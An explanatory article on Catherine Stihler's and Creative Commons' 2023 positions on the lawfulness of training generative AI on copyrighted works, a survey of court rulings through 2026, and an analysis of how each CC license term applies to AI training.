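# Catherine Stihler and Creative Commons on whether training generative AI on open works is lawful

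## What Stihler and Creative Commons said in 2023

Catherine Stihler is a Scottish former politician who led Creative Commons (CC), the nonprofit behind the most widely used open copyright licenses, from August 2020 to December 2023. In her last year there, generative AI (software that produces text, images or computer code on request) became a public controversy. Developers train these systems on huge collections of existing works, many of which are under copyright and many of which carry CC licenses. During 2023 CC took the position that US law generally allows this training without the copyright holder's permission, and that a CC license cannot forbid what the law allows. CC's staff wrote most of the legal argument, and the texts that Stihler signed in the same months are more guarded.

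### Copyright, exceptions and the six licenses

Copyright arises without registration. In most countries, as Stihler explained in *The commons and the future of creativity* (2024), copyright protects a book, a photograph or even a social media post from the moment its author fixes it in tangible form. In Britain and the United States that protection lasts until 70 years after the author's death, and until then other people need permission to copy or adapt the work. Copyright covers the particular expression, not facts or ideas. In an example from Creative Commons' *Copyright & Generative AI Training* (2026), the owners of Star Wars can stop a rival from selling another version of Star Wars, but they have no claim on stories about people fighting in space.

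An exception is a rule that lets someone use a protected work without the copyright holder's permission. Courts apply the main American exception, fair use, case by case, weighing four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the market for the original. European Union law is more specific. A 2019 directive permits "text and data mining", roughly any automated analysis of digital text and data that aims to find patterns, trends or correlations. Scientific researchers may mine works to which they have lawful access. Anyone else with lawful access may also mine them, for any purpose, unless the copyright holder has opted out in a form that machines can read.

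Training falls under these rules because it involves copying, one of the acts that copyright reserves to the owner. A developer collects and copies works, then has the model process them until its internal values capture statistical patterns, such as how sentences are put together or which words go with which shapes. The model normally uses the dataset only during training, and developers do not generally design it to store the works, although Creative Commons notes that it sometimes memorizes parts of them. But the developer has still made copies, so whether training needs permission depends largely on whether an exception covers them.

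CC's licenses are for copyright holders who want to give permission without answering each request separately. The six standard licenses combine four terms. All require attribution (BY). Some add ShareAlike (SA), which requires anyone who publishes an adaptation to release it under the same license. Some add NonCommercial (NC), and some add NoDerivatives (ND), which bars people from sharing altered versions. The six licenses are BY, BY-SA, BY-NC, BY-NC-SA, BY-ND and BY-NC-ND. Stihler estimated that people share at least three billion items online under CC licenses.

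### Stihler's earlier record on machine analysis

Stihler entered the European Parliament for Labour in 1999 and left in 2019 to run the Open Knowledge Foundation, which promotes open data. She moved to Creative Commons after 18 months, according to her author page there, *Catherine Stihler*.

Stihler's work in the European Parliament bears directly on the later dispute. The Parliament's *Copyright in the Digital Single Market* (2018), its report on the proposal that became the 2019 directive, names her as rapporteur for the internal market committee's opinion, the member who drafts the committee's position. Her draft went well beyond what the directive eventually allowed. COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain, welcomed it in *The draft IMCO opinion is clear* (2017) as an attempt to open text and data mining to any user in the EU, including businesses and journalists.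 OpenForum Europe, a think tank, said the draft would also drop the requirement that mining serve a particular purpose. The committee adopted its opinion in June 2017 by 19 votes to 7, with 6 abstentions, but with some amendments that IFLA, the international library federation, regarded as steps backwards.

Years before image generators reached the public, Stihler had argued that the law should let anyone analyze works by machine. She was a legislator proposing a change to European law. Her proposal is good evidence of her sympathies, but it does not suggest that she thought existing law already allowed training a commercial model.

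### The 6 February post

Creative Commons set out its general approach on 6 February 2023 in *Better Sharing for Generative AI*, prompted by a class action that three artists had just filed in the United States against Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt. The suit concerned Stable Diffusion, a tool that makes images from text prompts. The artists' attorneys were already suing GitHub and OpenAI over tools that write software.

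CC began by claiming that all creativity builds on earlier work. A cellist notices how Yo-Yo Ma arranges notes, and a painter picks up Dalí's surrealism. Luke Skywalker was a new character in an old story form, the hero's journey. CC then argued that generative AI can work in a similar way, because it extracts ideas and other information from past works during training and uses them to build new ones. For instance, an image generator comes to associate the word "dog" with certain shapes and colors.

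That comparison only partly supports CC's position, because a developer must copy an image to train on it, as CC acknowledged in the same post, while someone who looks at a painting makes no copy. CC argued that "this sort of copying can and should be permissible under copyright law". If the law treated training copies as infringing in themselves, it said, some creators would gain a monopoly over ideas, genres and new creative tools, and the commons (the stock of works that everyone may build on) would shrink.

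"Can and should" combines two claims that need different support, one about what the law is and one about what it ought to be. CC's position is also more modest than the post's tone suggests, because CC rejected only the view that such copying *always* infringes. A court could agree with that and still find that a particular developer had broken the law by using a particular dataset.

CC was blunter about the lawsuit. It called the artists' legal arguments "ill-founded" and promised to explain why in later posts. It also said copyright would not settle concerns about artists' jobs and pay, misinformation, privacy, and bias. It pointed with some approval to Stability AI's offer to let artists opt out of its training data, and compared this to web indexing, where search engines follow technical standards and custom, rather than law, in choosing what to leave out.

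The post is written in the first person plural and names no writer. The Integrity Institute, a think tank of technology professionals, discussed the post on its podcast and, in *Trust in Tech, Episode 9*, described it as a statement by Creative Commons. As chief executive, Stihler was responsible for what CC published, but there is no good reason to attribute these particular sentences to her.

Creative Commons published its legal explanation, *Fair Use*, eleven days later. OE Global's *Training AI for Generative*, a note on an open-education forum, attributes it to Stephen Wolfson. He went through the four fair use factors in turn and concluded, in the first person, that he believed training to be fair use.

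### The consultation and Stihler's update

CC spent much of the year asking people what they thought. On 22 February it held three online meetings, timed for different time zones. CC reported in *CC Community Input* that more than 65 people registered, including artists, librarians, lawyers and technologists. They discussed how generative AI systems work, how copyright applies to the inputs and outputs, and how copyright holders could opt in to or out of training datasets. The meetings were not a vote on CC's legal position, and the group was too small and self-selected to serve as one.

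Around mid-2023, Stihler reported on the wider consultation in *Update and Next Steps on CC's AI Community Consultation*, which Creative Commons lists under her name. It is her fullest signed statement from that year that touches on training and copyright, though it covers the subject in only half a sentence. She thought it important that copyright "continues to leave room" for learning from earlier works, including through automated analysis. She then immediately added that copyright is only one way of looking at AI.

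The phrase "continues to leave room" implies that the room already exists, but leaves unclear how much there is and whether it covers a company that copies billions of images to train a commercial product. Stihler did not mention fair use or the artists' suit. She wrote that laws differ around the world, that cases were in progress, and that some developers were unsure whether to go ahead at all, which suggests she regarded the legality of training as an open question in practice.

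Most of the update is about what people had told CC. Creators worried that companies were using their works to produce competing material. Other concerns were whether it is fair to artists that anyone can generate pictures in their style, and whether Wikipedia can keep going if people get answers from ChatGPT that originate in Wikipedia and never visit the site. Some developers wanted to respect creators' wishes whatever the law required, and many saw training on openly licensed material as a good fit with their own values. Stihler committed CC to clarifying how its licenses interact with AI, involving creators whom the debate had left out, and working with developers on transparency, credit, consent and choice. She also said that moral rights, the non-economic rights of authors, vary from country to country and make reuse uncertain, a difficulty the February post doesn't mention.

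Stihler left the licenses themselves to a later post by Kat Walsh, CC's general counsel, published on 18 August. Walsh wrote that there were "strong arguments that, in most cases," training would be fair use in the United States, but that the outcome might depend on the particular use. Walsh and Stihler were due to give a joint keynote the same day at Wikimania, the annual Wikimedia conference, in Singapore. The programme in Creative Commons' *CC at Wikimania 2023* (2023) listed an account of how CC's thinking on AI had developed and a look ahead at policy, but did not mention whether training is lawful.

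On 31 August, Creative Commons (2023) also published *Exploring Preference Signals for AI Training*, a post on preference signals, which are ways for creators to state how they want AI developers to use their work. An education news blog credited the post to Stihler a few days later. She may well have written it, but the attribution is second-hand. Its authorship matters little here because the post concerns what creators might ask for and does not argue that training is legal.

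### New York, the World Intellectual Property Organization and Mexico City

In September CC held two events in New York. The first was a workshop on the 12th at the offices of the law firm Morrison Foerster, and the second was a symposium the next day at New York University, with seven panels and about 100 participants. Stihler's report for Creative Commons is mainly a list of themes, including copyright, transparency, attribution, bias and economic fairness. She wrote that some speakers "suggested a sense of loss of control" because nobody had asked creators' permission, while others "reiterated the fundamental right for anyone to read and absorb knowledge", including by machine. She did not say which side was correct, though her wording leans slightly toward the second byCALLING its position a right and describing the first as a feeling.

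The following week Brigitte Vézina, CC's director of policy and open culture, spoke for CC at the World Intellectual Property Organization, the United Nations agency for copyright and patents. In her statement, which CC published in full, she called copyright "a rather blunt tool" and asked the agency not to promote its expansion. She warned that generative AI without proper guardrails could exploit creators and damage the commons. She also mentioned an open letter CC had just published from more than 70 artists who use the technology. On training, she repeated Stihler's sentence from the summer almost word for word, saying that copyright needs to continue to leave room for people to study and learn from previous works, including by automated means.

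A version of it appeared again in October, when CC held its global summit in Mexico City on AI and the commons. The day before the main programme, CC and the think tank Open Future ran a workshop for thirty legal scholars, experts and activists, according to Open Future's *Creative Commons Global Summit 2023*. The group's statement, published as Creative Commons' *Making AI Work for Creators and the Commons* (2023), set out seven principles for regulation. The first was that the law should continue to leave room for people to study existing works, including with machines. The group said that the legal status of training raised many questions around the world and that only a few jurisdictions had relatively clear rules. The statement gives the group's views, and CC offered it for further discussion. At the same summit, CC asked its community how CC should respond to the use of CC-licensed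 work in training, as the Collective Intelligence Project's *AI and the Commons* describes.

Stihler did not mention AI in her own reflections on the summit, *CC Global Summit 2023* (2023). She took responsibility, on behalf of CC's staff, for an entrance fee that was too high for Mexico and for late interpreting arrangements, and said the local organizers were not to blame.

### How firm Stihler was

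Stihler's signed texts are softer than the staff's legal posts. Wolfson believed that training is fair use, and Walsh saw strong arguments for it in most cases. In its submission to the US Copyright Office that autumn, which it summarized in *CC Responds to the United States Copyright Office Notice of Inquiry* (2023), CC made its strongest institutional statement, that training generative AI is generally fair use under current US law. Stihler did not make that claim in her consultation update, her New York report or her summit reflections.

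This is not evidence of a disagreement inside CC. Vézina used the same mild wording at the World Intellectual Property Organization, which suggests that it was CC's standard for audiences outside American law, where fair use is not the test. Stihler is also not a lawyer by training (her degrees are in geography, international relations, security studies and business), and she may have left legal conclusions to people who were. CC sent its Copyright Office submission while she was chief executive, so it is accurate to say that CC under Stihler held that training is generally fair use, but she did not say so in anything she signed.

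Stihler's last piece on the subject as chief executive, the Royal Society of Edinburgh essay already mentioned, favours the creators, if anything. The society released it as audio in January 2024. Stihler described artists who regard any generative AI as a threat to their livelihoods, others who object only to imitation of their style, and others who would accept use by nonprofits or small businesses but not by the largest technology companies. She ended by calling it "critical" that creators receive compensation for their works. If training is fair use, copyright law does not entitle them to payment for it, and she did not say where else the money should come from.

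Stihler had left CC by the time the recording appeared. CC announced her departure on 29 December 2023. In *Thank You Catherine Stihler* (2023), Delia Browne, the board's chair, credited her with the recovery of CC's finances and the year of consultation on AI, but did not say why she left. Anna Tumadóttir took over on an interim basis. She had joined CC in 2019 as director of product and had since been chief operating officer and then deputy chief executive. Creative Commons (2024) announced her permanent appointment on 10 April.

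## Whether copyright law lets developers train without permission

CC made its legal case twice in 2023, in Wolfson's post of 17 February and in its October submission to the US Copyright Office, whose inquiry drew more than 10,000 responses. Wolfson wrote about the artists' suit against Stability AI and Midjourney. Nearly four years after the artists sued, the court has not ruled on fair use. It will hear arguments on 29 September 2027 and has set no trial date, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026).

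In June 2025, two federal trial judges in California each held that a company's training of language models on books was fair use, though both had serious reservations. In September 2026, a federal appeals court rejected the same defense from a start-up that had trained a legal search engine on a rival's material. Williams concluded in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (November 2026) that American courts have not settled whether developers can train on copyrighted work without permission.

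### Using works as data

Wolfson's main argument concerned the first of the four fair use factors, the purpose of the use. Courts favor a use that is "transformative", meaning that it has a new purpose or character and does not simply replace the original. Wolfson argued that artists make pictures for people to look at, while Stable Diffusion's developers used them only as data, so what makes a picture worth looking at was irrelevant. The developers add random noise to a picture and train a neural network to remove the noise, while another tool relates the picture to its caption.

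In that post, Creative Commons relied on two older cases. In Authors Guild v. Google, an appeals court allowed Google to scan whole books to build a searchable database. In Kelly v. Arriba Soft, another appeals court allowed a search engine to show a photographer's pictures as thumbnails. Both companies needed the works to make a tool function, rather than to offer them as reading matter or art. Those tools helped people find the originals, whereas an image generator makes new pictures that people may use instead. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright holders, argued in a brief against OpenAI that neither precedent applies to AI training.

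Three months after Wolfson's post, the Supreme Court decided Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith. Warhol had based a portrait of the musician Prince on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, and the foundation had licensed the portrait to a magazine. Although Warhol had added a new style, the court ruled against the foundation on the first factor because both pictures served to illustrate magazine stories about Prince. Creative Commons told the Copyright Office that the ruling helped its case, because if courts must compare the specific uses, training a model is plainly different from displaying a picture.

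*Responsible AI Starts with Licensing* (Kaufman, 2025) quotes the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg, who drew nearly the opposite lesson from Warhol. Some copyright holders already sell their works as training data, and she suggested that a developer who copies such works for training without paying is using them for the same purpose as a paying customer. Kaufman works for the Copyright Clearance Center, which sells licenses, so he has an interest in her being right. Warhol doesn't settle the matter, because the result depends on whether a court compares training to looking at a picture or to buying a dataset.

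Both California judges ruled after Warhol and made the comparison much as CC had. In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reported. The same week, in Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria found Meta's use "highly transformative", according to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026). Both rulings support CC's prediction about the first factor for generative models.

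Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence is a harder case for CC. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, which are short statements of the points of law in a judicial opinion. ROSS wanted to build a search engine that answered plain-language questions with passages from judicial opinions. Its contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos, each pairing a legal question with four to six passages, and used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to frame the questions. ROSS then advertised its product directly against Westlaw, and some law firms switched.

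On 29 September 2026 the appeals court ruled for Thomson Reuters. Writing for the panel in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) explained that ROSS had wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and had used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose. She called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and noted that ROSS's system was not generative. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* described the decision as the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported that lawyers expect litigants to test its reach in the generative AI cases almost immediately.

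The ruling is difficult for CC because ROSS also used the works only as data. Its search engine returned passages from judicial opinions, not headnotes. On Wolfson's reasoning, that should have made the purpose transformative, but the court still ruled against ROSS, whose finished product did much the same job as Westlaw. The ruling doesn't refute Wolfson, but it means a developer needs to show more than that nobody reads the training copies. Some advocates of fair use think the panel was wrong. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argued that the panel had misapplied merger, the rule that denies copyright to wording when there are very few ways to express an idea.

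On the second factor, the nature of the works, Wolfson conceded that copyright protects creative pictures more strongly than factual writing but expected the difference to matter little. This factor did not decide any of the three American rulings.

### Whether models keep copies

On the third factor, the amount taken, Wolfson accepted that developers copy whole images. Google had copied whole books too, but the court in that case gave more weight to how much of each book users could see, which was only short snippets. He argued that image generators pass the same test because developers use the images only for as long as training requires and the models neither store nor reproduce them.

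That was too absolute even when he wrote it. In January 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had reported that Stable Diffusion could produce near-copies of about a hundred of the 350,000 training images they tested. Memorization was rare even among these images, which appeared especially often in the dataset. Kaufman quotes research, some of it by his colleagues, reporting that language models also sometimes reproduce exact or nearly exact passages thousands of words long. Creative Commons corrected its account in a January 2026 brief, calling memorization "generally uncommon" and noting that developers can take steps to prevent it and to block outputs that closely resemble the training works.

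Two European courts disagreed in November 2025 about whether a trained model contains copies of the works it was trained on. In London, the photo agency Getty Images argued that Stable Diffusion was itself an infringing copy of its pictures. The High Court rejected this because the model does not store them. In Munich, the music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs, which ChatGPT could reproduce in response to simple prompts. The regional court held that the model contained the lyrics and that OpenAI had infringed copyright by storing them there and by reproducing them in answers.

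The courts reached different results partly because GEMA could show that the model reproduced its lyrics. But they also disagreed about what a copy is. The Munich judges found it enough that the model's internal values fixed the lyrics in a form that a prompt could recover, even though nobody could identify a file containing them. Neither court ruled that training itself is unlawful. Getty had dropped its training claim during the trial because it lacked evidence that Stability AI had trained the model in Britain.

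American judges have not yet addressed memorization directly. The plaintiffs in Bartz did not allege that Anthropic's model Claude gave users infringing copies of their books. Music publishers make a stronger claim about song lyrics in another suit against Anthropic, and the court held a fair use hearing in that case on 30 October 2026. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that the judge called the company's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the kinds of output at issue. If a model gives users whole songs, Wolfson's comparison with Google's snippets works against the developer.

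### Harm to the market

Wolfson's treatment of the fourth factor is the weakest part of his post. He admitted that generated pictures might compete with the artists' own, and that this was probably one reason the artists had sued. He then proposed testing instead whether using pictures *as training data* harms the market for them, and answered that it does not, because the originals "were not in the data market".

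That answer depends on which market is considered, and some developers have since begun paying for training data, as CC acknowledged in its January 2026 brief. Copyright holders argue that every unlicensed copy therefore costs them a fee. Alsup and Chhabria both rejected this argument. Chhabria called it circular because a copyright holder loses a fee only if the law entitled it to one. The Copyright Office disagreed with the judges in its May 2025 report on training, saying that lost licensing income can count against fair use where a licensing market exists or is likely to develop.

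Chhabria was much more receptive to a theory called market dilution. A model trained on thousands of romance novels can generate an almost unlimited number of new ones. Even if none of them resembles a particular book, together they may draw readers away from human authors. He thought this kind of harm would often defeat fair use, however transformative the training. Meta won because the thirteen authors who sued had presented no meaningful evidence of such harm, so other developers could still lose to plaintiffs who do.

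The Copyright Office had endorsed the same dilution theory a month earlier, while admitting that its position was new. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* summarizes the Office's overall conclusion as being that some training may qualify as fair use and some may not. CC had asked the Office to accept that training *generally* qualifies, but it did not go that far. The Office's view does not bind courts, and Alsup disagreed with it about dilution. He compared the authors' complaint to an objection that teaching schoolchildren to write well will produce too many competing books.

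Alsup's comparison leaves out the difference in scale that worried Chhabria. Critics of dilution argue more persuasively that the rule would be hard to confine to AI. Copyright has never protected a novelist from other people's novels in the same genre. Authors Alliance, which promotes wide access to authors' work, made this argument in its brief in the OpenAI litigation, warning that "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it" (quoted in Kang, 2026, *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

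That litigation may produce the next important ruling. It combines a dozen or so suits by authors and news publishers before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the parties asked him in September 2026 to decide fair use without a trial, and that on 6 November he approved the filing of 56 outside briefs. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI has quoted 20 of them in its support, including one from the US government, and that several dispute the dilution theory.

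The dilution argument would probably be weaker for people who share work under CC licenses. A photographer who gives pictures away has few sales of those pictures to lose. Someone who uses a NonCommercial license and sells commercial rights separately has a better claim, because a company that would have bought those rights may generate a picture instead.

### Where the copies came from

Wolfson did not consider how a developer obtains the works, and CC's summary of its Copyright Office submission does not mention it either. The question was easy to miss in his example because the LAION dataset, used to train Stable Diffusion, is a list of more than five billion web links to images, most of which anyone could view.

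Anthropic downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites and kept them in a permanent central library, whether or not it used them for training. It also bought printed books and scanned them. Alsup treated each of these as a separate use. He ruled that training was fair use, and so was scanning books the company had bought. Building a library from pirated copies was not, and a later plan to train on some of them did not excuse it. He contrasted Anthropic with Google and its partner libraries, which had worked hard to keep their scans secure. Anthropic's copies, he wrote, "lacked internal controls limiting access and use", a line CC quotes in its 2026 brief.

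Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 a book. The court approved the settlement in July 2026, according to *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026). The payment covers the pirated library, not training, so it is poor evidence that developers must pay to train. The settlement also ended the case before an appeals court could review either half of Alsup's ruling.

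Meta had also taken books from pirate sites, but Chhabria judged the downloads by their eventual purpose, training, and held that they were fair too. Because the two trial judges disagree, a developer can't be sure how much the source of its copies matters.

This omission weakens CC's general claim more than its claim about open works. A person who posts an essay under a CC license has lawfully put it online for anyone to read, so a developer does not need a pirate site to get it. CC's January 2026 brief now lists how a developer acquired and stored its data among the questions that decide whether training is lawful.

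### The European exception and an Indian order

In the same brief, CC stated that AI training involves text and data mining and that the EU exception can therefore cover it. The EU's highest court has not yet confirmed this.

Kneschke v. LAION, the leading German case, supports CC only in part. LAION, the nonprofit behind the dataset, had downloaded a picture by the photographer Robert Kneschke to check that it matched its caption. In September 2024, the regional court in Hamburg held that the exception for scientific research covered the download, and a higher court in the city upheld the result in December 2025. But the case was about assembling a dataset, which comes before training a model. In GEMA, the Munich court refused to apply the mining exception to lyrics that a model had memorized, reasoning that keeping a work is not the same as analyzing it.

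The EU's Court of Justice received its first generative AI case from Hungary. Like Company, which runs news sites, complained that Google had trained its Gemini models on the company's articles and that the Gemini chatbot reproduced them in answers. On 3 November 2026, in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) advised the judges not to answer the two questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had used Like Company's articles for training (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). His opinion is not binding, and the court has yet to rule.

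Szpunar discussed training anyway, but warned that some of his views on it were provisional. He thought that training involves copying, so a developer needs an exception, and that the exception for text and data mining can apply. He also considered the "three-step test" in international copyright law, which allows exceptions only in special cases that neither conflict with the normal exploitation of a work nor unreasonably harm its owner. Kaufman holds that training without consent generally falls outside those limits, but Szpunar saw no reason in the test to read the mining exception more narrowly. His analysis is the best support CC's view of EU law has received so far, but the court may well decide the case without addressing the point.

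Indian law has no general fair use rule, but it permits "fair dealing" for listed purposes, including private use, which covers research. On 24 July 2026 Justice Amit Bansal of the Delhi High Court refused the news agency ANI an interim injunction against OpenAI and found that training falls under fair dealing, according to Kishor's *OpenAI can use copyrighted content to train ChatGPT* (2026). Verma, in *Has "private use" become an AI safe harbour?*, points out that this was only a preliminary view and that the finding stretches the private-use provision to cover commercial training. ANI has challenged the order, arguing that the judge in effect imported American fair use into a statute that does not contain it, according to Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026).

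### How CC summarizes the cases

CC now teaches these decisions to its community. Hollich's November 2026 slides, *AI, Copyright, and the Commons*, cover most of them in one line each.

| Case | Hollich's summary, shortened | Source of the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Bartz v. Anthropic | Training is fair use | US trial court, June 2025 |
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross | Training is not fair use | US appeals court, September 2026 |
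| ANI v. OpenAI | Training is fair dealing | Single judge in Delhi, interim order, July 2026 |
| Kneschke v. LAION | Nonprofit researchers may scrape works to build datasets | Hamburg trial court, September 2024; upheld on appeal, December 2025 |
| Getty Images v. Stability AI | The model is not an infringing copy | London trial court, November 2025 |
| GEMA v. OpenAI | ChatGPT infringed by storing and reproducing lyrics | Munich trial court, November 2025 |
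| Like Company v. Google | The mining exception allows training | Advocate general's opinion, November 2026 |

The list includes Ross and GEMA, so it is not slanted toward CC's side. Its summaries of the three European court rulings are fair. The summary of Like Company is the most misleading, because it presents an adviser's provisional view as an outcome. "Training is not fair use" is also far too broad a summary of Ross, which concerned a search engine built to compete with its source, and the summary of Bartz leaves out the pirated library. The list also omits Kadrey, in which the judge accepted CC's account of what training is for but still thought that developers would often lose.

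## What Creative Commons licenses control when a work is used for training

A CC license matters to a developer only if copyright law requires permission. This rule is the basis of Kat Walsh's August 2023 post for Creative Commons. She explained that copyright holders can use a CC license to permit anything that copyright reserves to them, but can't use one to prohibit what an exception already allows.

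Each CC license contains a clause, not invented for AI, that says its terms do not apply where a copyright exception covers the use. For example, a critic who quotes two lines of a poem under a NonCommercial license in a paid magazine usually relies on an exception and can ignore the NonCommercial term. Without that clause, people who chose an open license might claim more control than people who reserved all their rights. Rhea Myers, an artist who once worked for CC, argues in rhea.art's *LLMs Must be of The Commons* that the licenses grant extra permissions and "do not add restrictions over baseline copyright law".

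In May 2025 Creative Commons published a legal primer that presents the rule as a two-step test. A developer first asks whether copyright requires permission for its planned use. The license is irrelevant if it doesn't, and otherwise the developer asks which of the license's conditions apply. The answers can differ because training on a picture, publishing a dataset that contains it and generating a similar picture are separate uses.

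Passing this test does not make training lawful in every respect. Walsh warned that CC licenses deal only with copyright, and that privacy law applies separately to personal data. A photographer who licenses a portrait can't waive the privacy rights of the person in it. Spichtinger recounts that in 2019 IBM researchers used more than a million CC-licensed photos from Flickr to train a facial recognition system without notifying the photographers. The artist Adam Harvey, quoted in HOLO's *Creative Commons Licenses Feed Biometric Datasets, Adam Harvey Warns*, says CC licenses make such datasets easier to assemble because they let anyone redistribute the image files. His claim that people have "virtually no legal recourse" seems too strong, since the license leaves any privacy claim intact.

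### The four terms

The primer has one set of answers about what the licenses legally require and another for developers who want to follow the licenses even where the law may not require it.

| Term | When it applies, if the use needs permission | CC's cautious advice |
|---|---|---|
| BY | When the developer publicly shares the work or an adaptation | Give credit, at least through a link to the source of the dataset |
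| SA | When the developer publicly shares an adaptation | Release models and outputs based on the work under the same license |
| NC | Always, even for private copying | Keep every stage noncommercial, from copying the data to sharing the model |
| ND | When the developer publicly shares an adaptation | Leave the work out of the training data |

The NC term restricts more than the other three because it also applies to private copying. An NC license permits copying only for noncommercial purposes, so it doesn't cover a commercial copy even if the copy never leaves the company's servers. The other three terms concern what people share with the public. The current ND licenses, for example, let people make altered versions as long as they don't publish them.

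CC warned that its cautious advice assumes the most restrictive reading of the law and will probably lead to "overcompliance". If a court decided that a model was an adaptation of the works used to train it, for example, releasing the model would breach the license of every ND work in the training data. A developer can't easily remove one picture's influence from a finished model, so the safe course under CC's advice is to leave ND pictures out of training.

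Authors can easily mistake this caution for a legal right. In the University of Aberdeen's *Creative Commons Licenses and GenAI* (2024), Varina Jones-Reid of the open research team advised authors to assume that training needs permission, because if it doesn't, they can do nothing about it. On that assumption, she thought NC would "probably" stop companies like Microsoft and Google from training on a work, and ND would seem to prevent training too. CC's legal analysis supports her on NC but not on ND, because developers do not publish their training copies.

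### One photograph in three situations

Suppose a photographer posts a picture of a lighthouse under BY-NC-SA, and a company downloads it to train an image generator that it will sell by subscription.

If an exception covers the training, the license has no effect on the copies made for it. The company doesn't have to credit her, may charge for the generator and can keep the model private, just as if she had reserved all her rights. But the exception may not cover the company's other uses of the file. If the company published a dataset containing the picture, it would have to comply with the license or rely on another exception.

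Spichtinger, who studies open science at the Ludwig Boltzmann Gesellschaft in Austria, describes this situation less favorably than CC does. He writes that companies relying on fair use could ignore terms such as NC, and that the EU's mining exceptions could also be used to "circumvent" the licenses. CC's position is that the license never covered that use, so there is nothing to circumvent. Spichtinger's practical concern still stands, though, because research funders such as the European Commission require CC licenses, and he thinks legal uncertainty may make researchers less willing to share their data.

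If no exception applies, the company would need permission, and BY-NC-SA gives none for commercial copying, even if the company credits the photographer. It would have to leave the picture out or buy a separate license from her. The appeals court found that no exception applied to ROSS, which has asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*.

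Only the NC term produces this result. If she had chosen BY-SA, the company could have made the same copies lawfully, and it would owe her credit only once it shared the picture or an adaptation. On CC's reading, works under BY, BY-SA and BY-ND are therefore unusually safe training data, because a developer may copy them however courts rule on exceptions. A university that trained a model for noncommercial research could use even the BY-NC-SA picture.

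In the third situation, a subscriber enters a prompt and the generator returns a near-copy of the lighthouse picture. Permission to train does not settle whether the company may supply that output. *Mapping the Impact of Share Alike/Copyleft Licensing on Machine Learning* (Szkalej and Senftleben, 2024), for instance, concludes that the EU mining exceptions cover building a model but not what it later generates. Unless another exception applies, the company has to rely on the license, and selling access to the picture breaches the NC condition. If delivering the picture to a subscriber counts as public sharing, the company must also credit the photographer and license any altered version under BY-NC-SA.

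She would first have to find the near-copy. The primer notes that such outputs are currently the only way to tell that a model has memorized a work, and that not all memorization infringes copyright. Creative Commons' *Copyright and Generative AI Issue Brief Jan 2026* (2026) adds that a developer's precautions may count when a court assesses liability. Its example is a filter that blocks pictures resembling famous Star Wars characters. Such a filter would probably not recognize an obscure lighthouse.

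### Whether ShareAlike reaches a model

ShareAlike is meant to stop people from taking from the commons without giving anything back. Wikipedia's text, for example, is under BY-SA. If training on it needed permission and the resulting model counted as an adaptation, a company that published the model would have to release it under BY-SA too.

Szkalej and Senftleben, two copyright scholars at the University of Amsterdam, doubt that a trained model counts as an adaptation under the licenses. The licenses define an adaptation as material that derives from the work and modifies it in a way that requires the copyright holder's permission. The scholars therefore ask whether the author's protected creative choices are still discernible in the result. They describe a trained model as "merely a giant collection of data points and vectors", which is not an adaptation if it contains no protected traces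 of the works.

The Munich court later found that OpenAI's model contained song lyrics. If other courts agree, a model that has memorized BY-SA text may fail the test that Szkalej and Senftleben proposed. Even then, ShareAlike would be hard to apply, because a model might contain passages from one article under BY-SA and another under BY-NC-SA. No single license would satisfy both, since BY-SA allows commercial use and BY-NC-SA forbids it.

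Andrés Guadamuz, who teaches intellectual property law at the University of Sussex, was more categorical. He publishes his blog, TechnoLlama, under BY-NC-SA, and in late 2023 considered whether he could sue a company that trained a model on it. He thought he could not, because the company would copy his posts but not share them, and copyright does not give him control over statistical information about his words. A poem written by a chatbot would also not, in his view, be a derivative of his blog. He concluded that CC licenses are "fully compatible with AI training".

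Guadamuz's reasoning is persuasive for BY and SA, but weaker for the NC term in his own license. NC restricts copying itself, so a company that copied his blog for a commercial model would need a copyright exception. He expects exceptions to cover much of this copying, though he acknowledged that American courts had not yet decided.

The case for applying ShareAlike is stronger for datasets. Szkalej and Senftleben argue that someone who publishes a curated dataset containing BY-SA works may have to pass the SA condition on to the developers who download it. If the publisher fails to do so, those developers may lack the lawful access that the EU mining exceptions require, and so be unable to rely on them. But the licenses also state that purely technical modifications never create an adaptation, and resizing pictures or converting files may count as purely technical. The publisher would then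 be sharing the original works, and would still have to keep the credits and license notices.

Some people want ShareAlike to force developers to open their models. Myers agrees that models should belong to the commons, but thinks such restrictions on training data are "probably unenforceable."

### What counts as credit

A model has no obvious place to credit each of the millions of works used to train it. CC's primer suggests linking to the dataset's source, or preferably to the particular work when a system can connect that work to an answer, as some can by looking up documents before responding. The licenses allow credit in any reasonable manner that suits the medium.

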